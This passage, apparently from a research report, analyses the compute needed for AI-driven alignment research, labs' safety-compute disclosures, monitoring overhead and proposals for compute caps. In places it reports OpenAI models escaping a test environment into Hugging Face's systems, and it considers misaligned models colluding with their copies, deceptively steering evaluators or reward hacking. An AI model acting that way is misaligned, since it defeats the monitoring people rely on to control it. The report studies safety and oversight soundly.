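| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45 |
| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | 380 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law with 45% of the work fixed, so progress can rise at most 2.2-fold. A small fleet's results don't depend much on σ, since ten times the labor gives two to five times the progress in every row but the first. For the very large fleets in the earlier sections, σ matters more than almost any other number.

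*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ using 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It measures how much the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A strong response implies a high σ.

The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, was 2.58, which would make the two easy to swap. The second was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

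The two estimates count different inputs. The first uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if compute could do some of the work of people. The second counts experiments near the size of the company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

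Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but adding the size of the training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correctly specified.

The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with a dollar of research for every three dollars of training, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in all years. Their second estimate defines the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so by assumption that number never changed. This makes it hard to learn how companies trade researchers against experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also combine researchers with sales staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and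 salary websites.

Even good data from those years might not settle the question for AARs. Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all of the research up to 2024, and no company in that period had a thousand times more labor per chip than another. The elasticity could also change as the fleet grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how inputs that help a lot at first can become bottlenecks, for example if AIs can do most of the research but lack the taste to pick good projects. It lists the shares of R&D spending on people, experiments and inference among the most useful facts AI companies could publish.

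Without that information, people who model AI progress mostly rely on assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, a laboratory that doubles its AARs but not its experiment compute makes no extra algorithmic progress.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute and treats research tasks as complements. More efficient AI supplies more labor for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A lab whose AARs can't do some essential task would gain more from a better model than from more AARs.

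### Nine hundred times the labor

Another way to estimate the effect is to ask people who run the experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times the labor. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on additional chips.

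The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labor wouldn't help enormously.

Greenblatt's formula gives 42 times the progress for 900 times the labor, and the version with σ = 0.5 gives 2.2 times. The researchers' range falls roughly between them. The comparison isn't exact, because the interviewers asked about overall AI progress, which comes partly from bigger training runs that the extra labor wouldn't affect. To match the researchers' estimates, software progress alone would have to speed up by more than 2 to 20 times.

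The interviews are more useful for the researchers' reasons than for their guesses. Coding time usually limits small experiments, so the researchers expected AI labor to speed these up a lot. Large experiments benefit less, since people already find most of the bugs at small scale. Many small experiments can replace a few large ones only if the results carry over to large models, and one researcher warned that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, but it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

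The researchers disagreed most about whether AIs could choose better experiments. One thought that people were already good at this and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AIs might find more of them. The interviewers spoke to only five researchers, all of whom they knew professionally, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers were also guessing in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

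In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in coding skill didn't matter. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

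If an AAR gets 2.3 times as much from each chip, a laboratory effectively has 2.3 times the experiment compute. In Greenblatt's formula, that raises progress by about 45%, on top of any gain from extra labor. This efficiency gain is good evidence against the view of the researcher who thought people were already close to the limit. It is weaker evidence that large fleets would help, because the gain comes from better judgment, which more copies of the same model would not add. The doubling also has to slow down at some point, since even a perfectly chosen experiment uses some compute.

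### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence from a company that already uses a lot of AI labor. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought, very tentatively, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

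The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also based its conclusions on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

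Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, estimated how much extra labor it would take to double the pace of progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total pace to double. She uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, which makes the exponent on labor 0.5, so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that Anthropic now needs about 10 times the labor to keep up the pace. Staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

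If she is right, Anthropic got twice the progress from about ten times the labor. That is a poor return per unit of labor, but a very good one for Anthropic because the labor is cheap.

Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but he says it didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become K times more productive has a strong reason to give them K times as many chips, because the extra ideas are of little use if nobody tests them. In Greenblatt's formula, progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the increase due to AI labor and 45% to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, and gets 44% from AI labor and 36% from experiment compute.

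The numbers describe what a company ought to have done, and Tadepalli doesn't have Anthropic's actual figures for experiment compute. He admits that his split assumes the hundredth extra chip costs as much as the first. The cost probably rises, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. But by his calculation, AI labor reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling and Anthropic has made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Such a slow adjustment seems unlikely for a company whose total spending on compute grows fourfold a year. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

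METR did report that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year. Tadepalli's answer is that this is true because Anthropic can keep adding chips. The public can't check either view, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.)

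The disagreement matters for alignment teams even if it is partly about who gets the credit. If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive and the company also doubles its capabilities teams' experiment compute, those teams make twice the progress. An alignment team that gets the same AIs but no additional chips makes only 1.46 times the progress, and it falls further behind each time this happens.

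### The same chips in three kinds of alignment research

Almost all of this evidence is about capabilities research. Alignment research differs from it in some ways that favor using many AI researchers and in others that don't.

Much empirical alignment research starts from a finished model and trains it a little further, as the AARs in Anthropic's August study did. One researcher Forethought interviewed said this kind of work uses a small fraction of a company's compute and is limited more by talent than by chips. The exponent on labor is probably higher for this work than for capabilities research. In the August study, each AAR used about $4 of thinking and perhaps $1 to $3 of GPU time per hour, so thinking made up 57% to 80% of the cost, at or above Greenblatt's 55%.

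Other alignment questions have to be studied on models close to the ones that labs sell. A lab might want to know whether a method that removes deception from a small model still works on its next product, or whether a large model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested. Anthropic's two trials on production models had mixed results, so a lab can't assume that what it learns on small models will carry over to production models.

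Conceptual work, such as looking for flaws in the argument that an AI is safe, needs almost no experiments, so it could use as many AARs as the lab can run.

The table shows how many AARs the 20,000 H100e from the middle reading of the pledge could support in each case. It uses the earlier estimate that 2,000 H100e can supply the inference for 11,900 copies, and it counts each AAR-hour as one hour of human work, which is generous.

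| Kind of research | Chips per AAR for experiments | AARs | Years of human work per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 0 | 119,000 | 10,000 |
| Small models (2 to 7 billion parameters) | 1 | 17,000 | 1,400 |
| Medium models (32 to 72 billion parameters) | 8 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Models close to current products | 100 (a guess) | 200 | 17 |

The same chips can do about 600 times as much work on conceptual problems as on the largest models. The estimate for conceptual work depends on how much compute AARs need to think, which is very uncertain. If they need twelve times as much, as the August prices might suggest, the first row drops to about 800 years a week. The last row hardly changes, because thinking is a small part of its total.

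Under these assumptions, Leike's target of thousands of years of work a week is feasible for conceptual work and research on small models, but far out of reach for research on models close to current products. AARs that use experiment compute more efficiently would narrow the gap, and *TasteVal* suggests they might narrow it a lot. AARs would probably also do much of the work on small models first and test only the most promising ideas on larger ones.

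Alignment research also lacks a feedback loop that helps capabilities research. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for even better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would start to accelerate on its own if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. A method that makes a model less sycophantic usually doesn't make the next AAR less expensive to run or more capable. Alignment teams do benefit when capabilities teams improve the models that AARs run on, but by then the models they have to make safe are more capable too.

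### When judgment is the limit

There is reason to doubt the figure of 10,000 years of conceptual work a week. A laboratory has enough compute to produce that much text, so something other than compute must limit how much of it is useful.

Carlsmith sees evaluation as the main problem. Other researchers can test an AAR's claim that a training method reduces deception by running the method and measuring the result. But if an AAR argues that a certain kind of AI would never seek power, no experiment can currently settle the question. Human experts have to judge the argument, and they still disagree on many of the basic questions in alignment. Trainers therefore can't reliably reward good answers, which makes it hard to train AIs to do conceptual work like this well. It is also hard to notice when an AI is wrong or deliberately steering people toward a bad conclusion.

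Humans could not review everything at these scales. If each AAR kept up the August pace of at least one short paper every hour and a half, the 11,900 AARs that do a thousand years of work a week would write at least 1.3 million papers in that week. If each paper took an hour to review, the laboratory would need about 33,000 full-time reviewers, more than three times Epoch AI's guess at the total staff of the leading laboratories. The August researchers could let a program score every method and read only the best, but the laboratory would need reviewers to pick out the best 1% of conceptual papers.

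More AARs can do some of the judging. One AAR could look for errors in another's argument, or two could debate a question before a human judge who only has to follow the points they disagree on. Checking would then use part of a laboratory's inference compute, and the researcher-equivalents in the earlier fleet estimates would need to include the checkers. But copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and a misaligned model might cooperate with its copies, so adding checkers helps only if they fail in different ways from the AARs they check.

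Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first and using it to get better at evaluation. AARs could run experiments on how well people catch planted errors with AI assistance, on whether an AI trained on questions with known answers stays honest on questions without them, and on tools that detect deception inside a model. People can measure the results of all these experiments, so the AARs' work on them is easier to trust. If the tools work, the laboratory can use them to judge conceptual research that it couldn't have trusted before.

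The plan is reasonable, and it changes what a laboratory should do with its first AARs. Anthropic's April AARs have already done well on weak-to-strong supervision, one of the problems the plan depends on, but only on tasks with an answer key.

The plan is weakest where it moves from questions with known answers to questions without them. A laboratory can show that its AI judges are accurate on mathematics, code, and old scientific disputes that have since been settled. It then has to decide whether that accuracy extends to arguments about AIs more capable than any that exist, and that decision is itself conceptual alignment research. More experiments can narrow the gap, for example by testing judges on increasingly hard questions whose answers the researchers have hidden. But a fairly small number of people decide how far to trust the judges beyond that, and adding AI researchers doesn't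 make those people any faster.

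## What laboratories now spend on safety

Outsiders have had to guess how much of its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute OpenAI kept. Anthropic, by contrast, published an estimate on September 17, 2026 that about 6% of its AI research and development compute had gone to safety research between July 13 and July 20.

A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute because it shows where developers are putting their effort and would be one of the easier things to verify if laboratories ever agreed to slow down.

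### What counts toward the 6%

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate because it used a narrow definition of safety. The company left out any work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse.

The remaining research makes AI safer, or finds out whether it is safe, without also making it more capable. The first section's hypothetical project, on whether training a model to flatter people also makes it hide its coding mistakes, would presumably count because the team is only trying to find something out. If the team then trained a model to stop hiding its mistakes, the compute used for that training might not count, because customers would also get a better programmer.

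Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share is a poor guide to the company's overall effort. That is a fair point while people do the research, since a laboratory could assign a third of its researchers to safety and still report 6% if they mostly ran small experiments. The argument weakens as AI takes over the work, because a laboratory adds AARs by giving them chips, so the compute share also starts to measure the size of the staff.

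### One week in July

A week of measured use is better evidence than a promise because the compute has already been used, but it doesn't show a trend. A company could have reported 6% in July whether its safety share had doubled or halved over the past year.

The week may not have been typical, either. According to a company filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic can move its chips between customers, training, research and internal needs, so the safety share could change a lot in a few days. Suppose safety normally gets 8% of research compute, but for two months of the year a final training run takes half the research chips and cuts every other project's share by half. Safety's share drops to 4% during the run and averages 7.3% over the year. A company that disclosed a single week would report either 4% or 8%, depending on which week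 it chose.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators have started work. If they tracked the split every week, the result would no longer depend on which week was chosen, but they would still have to decide what counts as safety.

### The 12% for AI-driven research

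Anthropic also published a figure of about 12%, and press reports differ on what it measures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's research compute that week. IT之家 reports that 12% is the safety share within AI-driven research, which would be twice the share for research as a whole. IT之家 published a day after the disclosure and described the methods in much more detail, which is some reason to prefer its version.

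Neither version gives the compute that automated safety researchers used. If EconoTimes is right, the 6% and the 12% may overlap. AI agents could have done all of the safety research or none of it, so automated safety research used between 0% and 6% of research compute.

If IT之家 is right, we also need to know what fraction, a, of Anthropic's research compute went to AI-driven work. Automated safety research then used 0.12 × a of research compute. That can't exceed the 6% that all safety research used, so a is at most one half. If a were a quarter, automated safety work would have used 3% of research compute, or half of the safety total. Safety would then make up 12% of AI-driven research and only 4% of the rest. That would fit the results of Anthropic's published AAR studies, where the AARs did well on small models with automatic scoring.

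Anthropic's separate measure of automation doesn't supply the missing number, because it measures a share of the work rather than compute. A task that takes an agent ten minutes may use a tiny fraction of the compute of one that ties up a thousand chips. IT之家 reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading seems to mean that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, which is close to what an AAR does, though Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. To get the figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then looked into how the company does each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was.

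### From research compute to all compute

Besides doing research, laboratories use chips to serve customers and screen for misuse, and some chips sit idle. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so we multiply it by the fraction of all compute that goes to research to get a share of the total.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was about half. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a proposal by Dean and Larsen, who helped create AI 2027, describes a hypothetical laboratory that isn't slowing down. It uses 68% of its compute for research, with 64% going to capabilities and 4% to other research. The rest is split between serving customers (19%), idle capacity (7%), safeguard classifiers (4%), and serving customers whose conversations the company later trains on (2%). Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier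 laboratory's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers.

| Division of compute | Research share of all compute | 6% of research compute, as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 3.0% |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 68% | 4.1% |
| One laboratory's 2026 accounts, from Gan | 73% | 4.4% |

The bottom row counts all compute not used for customers as research, including idle chips, so it may be slightly high. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute money on customers in the first half of 2026, so 4% is a reasonable estimate for its safety research.

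The invented splits show what their creators considered normal. In Dean and Larsen's example, the 4% for other research is 5.9% of all research compute, which is so close to the 6% Anthropic disclosed that they may have based it on that figure. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capabilities, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Safety then gets 9% of research compute, 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported.

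Anthropic's 4% is a fifth of the 20% that OpenAI pledged, but OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, while Anthropic's figure covers all the compute it had in July 2026. If Anthropic's fleet has grown as fast as its spending on compute, it would have had around 2 million H100e by mid-July, up from the 1 million or more it probably had at the end of 2025. Four percent of that is 80,000 H100e, which is four times the middle reading of OpenAI's pledge and equal to the highest. Twenty percent would have been 400,000.

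An estimate based on spending is similar. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If two thirds of that went to research, 6% of its research spending was about $400 million, or $31 million a week. At $2 per GPU-hour, 80,000 H100e cost $27 million a week.

Under the last section's assumptions, 80,000 H100e running only AARs and their experiments could do about 5,700 years of human work a week on small models, 800 on medium models, and 70 on models close to current products. So a laboratory that spends 6% of its research compute on safety could already meet Leike's target of thousands of years a week if small models were enough and it gave all of its safety chips to AARs.

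Anthropic's published AAR studies used far less than that. The main experiments of April and August, excluding the trials on production models, used roughly 60,000 GPU-hours if we convert the cost of the AARs' thinking at $2 per GPU-hour. Running 80,000 H100e for one week gives 13 million GPU-hours, so both studies together would use less than half a percent of that week's safety compute. The rest presumably went to experiments that people ran, tests of new models and automated work that the company hasn't published. If those figures are about right, Anthropic could run AAR experiments a hundred times as large without raising the share of its compute that goes to safety, though it would have fewer chips for other safety work.

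### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. According to Constantin (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026), the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, and OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring.

The announcement followed two events. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped from their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well on internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training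 run on hold.

The 20% figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored work uses 100 chips, monitoring it takes 20 more, or a sixth of the combined 120. The increase in OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work the system covers. Covering a tenth of OpenAI's compute would add 2% to the total, and covering half would add 10%.

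Money spent on monitoring AI agents pays for oversight, which is different from alignment research. If researchers discover a training method that makes models less deceptive, a laboratory can use it on later models without paying for the discovery again. Monitoring protects only the work it covers, so the laboratory has to keep paying for it, and pays about twice as much if it runs twice as many agents. Good monitoring can stop a misaligned agent before it does much harm, but it doesn't change the agent's aims.

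Monitoring helps research a little, because it catches real misbehavior that researchers can study. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions in August, and that staff review about 50 high-priority conversation records a week. Some of those cases may be very useful to alignment researchers, but nearly all of the monitoring compute goes to checking ordinary actions.

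A laboratory that takes the compute for monitoring from a fixed safety budget could quickly run short of compute for research. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring all the research at a laboratory that spends two thirds of its compute on research would add 13% to its compute use, more than three times the share that Anthropic's safety research appears to use. Alignment research would also cost more, because AARs change training code and launch experiments, and a careful laboratory would monitor them too. A 20% overhead would raise the bill for Leike's thousand years of work a week from $44 million to $53 million at the April rate.

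OpenAI could also easily keep its 2023 pledge through monitoring, without doing any alignment research, because it says the pledge covers safety work across the whole company. Under the middle reading, the pledge amounts to 20,000 H100e, which is what it would take to monitor 100,000 H100e of risky work. That is 1.5% of OpenAI's projected fleet of about 6.8 million H100e at the end of 2026.

### What the same share would buy elsewhere

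Other laboratories may devote a larger or smaller share to safety than Anthropic, so applying its 6% to them only gives a sense of scale. If a laboratory used half its compute for research, 6% of that would be 3% of its fleet. By Epoch AI's fleet estimates for the end of 2025, that is about 20,000 H100e at xAI, 51,000 at OpenAI and a little under 75,000 at Google DeepMind. Meta is harder to estimate because its AI laboratory shares chips with the rest of the business. The xAI figure matches the middle reading of OpenAI's pledge, so even the smallest of these fleets could support many AARs at Anthropic's rate.

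The compute that laboratories use for safety research is a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced laboratories together probably had less than half. If all five used 4% of their compute for safety research, that would be less than 2% of the world's compute. Governments, universities or other companies could in principle rent far more than that for alignment research, though they would usually have to study open models instead of the laboratories' newest ones.

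Real figures from different laboratories would be comparable only if the laboratories measured the same thing. Chips are easy enough to count, but it is harder to agree on which experiments were about safety. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, and IT之家 lists a common method and independent verification among the unsolved problems.

### When one experiment does both

Much of the best-known alignment work also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly to get AI to do what people want, and companies now use it to make chatbots that people will pay for. In Anthropic's August study, the AARs' best method for reducing reward hacking closed 96% of the gap, and a model that stops exploiting flaws in its tests is probably also a better programmer. The overlap is even clearer in weak-to-strong supervision. The score in the April study measures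 how much of a strong model's performance a weak teacher can bring out, so a strict count of safety spending could exclude the whole study as capabilities research.

Suppose a laboratory uses 6% of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 14% on work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 80% on work that only improves capabilities. It would report a safety share of 6% under Anthropic's definition, or 20% if it counted the mixed work as safety. That difference, for the same research, is as large as the one between Anthropic's disclosure and OpenAI's headline figure. The 14% is invented, and the true amount of mixed work at any laboratory could easily be larger.

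Outsiders can't determine how much compute laboratories use for safety research by looking at the chips. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but have more difficulty telling safety research from capabilities research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, focus on capabilities work rather than safety work. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they need a definition of what the limit covers. They set three conditions for it. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially. It should still work when companies change or relabel their projects to get around it. It should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how it classifies a project, even if they disagree about how much the project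 helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work is an easy definition that meets all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute on safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they exempt some kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exemptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both. Without the safety exemption, companies would have to divide the same limited compute between alignment and capabilities research.

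They err toward counting harmless work as capabilities rather than letting capabilities work pass as something else. This makes sense for a limit, because companies benefit from calling mixed work safety, both when they advertise their safety spending and when a rule restricts capabilities. Anthropic's definition also errs on the strict side, which makes its 6% more believable as a minimum.

The same caution leads to an underestimate of how much alignment research a laboratory does. Mixed projects counted as capabilities work are left out of the safety total, including projects that alignment researchers consider among their most important. A strict limit on capabilities work might also discourage these projects. A laboratory that had used up its capabilities allowance could still run a narrow safety experiment of little value, but it would have to cancel something else to work on better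 methods of supervising strong models.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, since misclassifying it barely changes the total. That is true of conceptual alignment research done by people, which uses hardly any chips. But if a laboratory put 100,000 AARs on conceptual questions, their thinking would take about 17,000 H100e by the earlier estimate. Classifying the work correctly would then matter, and it would be hard, because reasoning about how a powerful AI might behave can also suggest how to build one.

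Building the AARs raises the same difficulty. Dean and Larsen classify any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, including experiments to improve algorithms, training more capable AIs and any inference that supports these. Under that rule, training an AI to do research at a human level is capabilities work, even if the laboratory plans to use it only for alignment. Leike's timetable for the Superalignment team left only the last of the four years for running the automated researcher. Even if OpenAI had given the team all the compute it promised, much of that compute could have counted as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's rule until the automated researcher was ready.

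## Proposals to reserve compute for safety research

Anthropic decides how much of its research compute goes to safety, and it could cut the 6% it reported for July to 3% without breaking any rule. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed setting such shares by law or public commitment. Most of them also want pacing, which means deliberately delaying when companies build AI of a given capability. Taking chips away from capabilities research would directly cause such a delay.

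### Minimum shares

The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. About a week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) set out four options for US regulation, developed over most of a week.

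Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. After that, the government could choose among three options. It could set minimum compute shares, or it could limit which models a company may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. It could also set a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether each company is under it. They think the ceiling would be the best system if it worked, but the hardest to run well.

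The minimum shares in their example are 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for what they call transparent safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to decide whether a project was about safety. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would have to share its discoveries with its competitors.

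This proposal is a clever way to avoid the classification problem, but some safety work, such as finding new ways to break a model's safeguards, is risky to publish. The exceptions would presumably cover that work, and companies would have a reason to apply them to other work too.

The two minimums add up to 95%, which leaves 5% for capabilities research and everything else. In the AI Futures Project's own later example, idle chips alone take 7%, so both minimums can be met only if idle chips don't count toward the total. The quarter reserved for safety would be about six times the 4% of all compute that Anthropic's safety research appears to use. For a fleet of 2 million H100e, it would be 500,000 H100e instead of 80,000.

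Lifland and colleagues want the government to adjust the 70% and 25% minimums according to how fast the leading models are improving, as measured by something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. A wrong starting share would then matter less if the government measured progress well and acted quickly.

### Audited disclosures and a cap

By November the group's first step had become audited accounts of how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any slowdown depends on these accounts. A company might promise to delay a training run or keep its monitoring switched on, then break the promise on chips the auditors don't know about. The auditors therefore have to check what the known chips are doing and make sure there are no hidden ones.

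Lifland also warns against delaying only the big training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the company would build up a stock of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump when training resumed, or be stolen before then. He calls this a software overhang, and it is his main reason for wanting to limit the compute used for everyday research as well.

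A week later Dean and Larsen described how the accounts would work. A company would log every job run on its chips, including the job's owner, the type of chip, the GPU-hours and the code or data used. It would convert usage on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities research.

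Companies would then move compute away from capabilities research until it was under a cap. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with the two allocations below. The paced column leaves one percentage point unexplained, which is probably the customer conversations the company trains on.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
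| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers whose conversations the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the conversations, loses 46 points. Of these, 32 go to customers and only seven to non-capabilities research, the same as to the safeguard classifiers. The proposal is mainly about slowing down, and extra safety research is a fairly small part of it. It still changes the balance between capabilities research and other research a lot. In the first column, a company uses 16 chips for capabilities research for every one it uses for other research, and in the second it uses fewer than two.

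The August plan sets a minimum amount of compute for safety, while the November plan caps compute for capabilities. If safety researchers can't think of enough good projects, a company under the August plan still has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, but under the November plan it can sell the spare compute to customers.

### Why a 15% cap might buy a year

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They call the estimate rough. It presumably comes from the group's forecasting model of AI progress, which the group uses to estimate delays from other policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports those other delays as medians of wide ranges.

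A simpler calculation gives about the same answer. The cap cuts the compute for capabilities work from 66% of the fleet (counting the conversations) to 15%, a factor of 4.4. If the fleet grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will match 66% of today's fleet after about 13 months, so the cap delays the company's capabilities compute by about that long.

The cap covers both the AIs' thinking and their experiments, so AI labor can't easily make up for the missing chips. Human researchers could make up for some of them, which would shorten the delay, but slower growth in the chip fleet would lengthen it. If the fleet only doubled each year, the capped company would need just over two years to get back to where it started.

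Dean and Larsen say a year's delay most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They estimate how much delay a particular cap would produce, not how much time or compute alignment research needs.

### A quarter by 205 points

One other proposal does try to derive the share of compute that should go to safety. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls on AI companies to commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that.

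The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital cost, according to ptd's reading of two industry sources. The figure is the midpoint of that range.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing Chernobyl, whose damage ptd puts at $700 billion, with the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whose damage ptd puts at $3–6 billion. Chernobyl was 117 to 233 times worse, or 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. In the past, five points on the index corresponded to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that AI can do, and ptd assumes that danger doubles at the same rate. Epoch AI rated the strongest public model at the time of the hack, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169, and adding 34 to 39 points gives 203 to 208.

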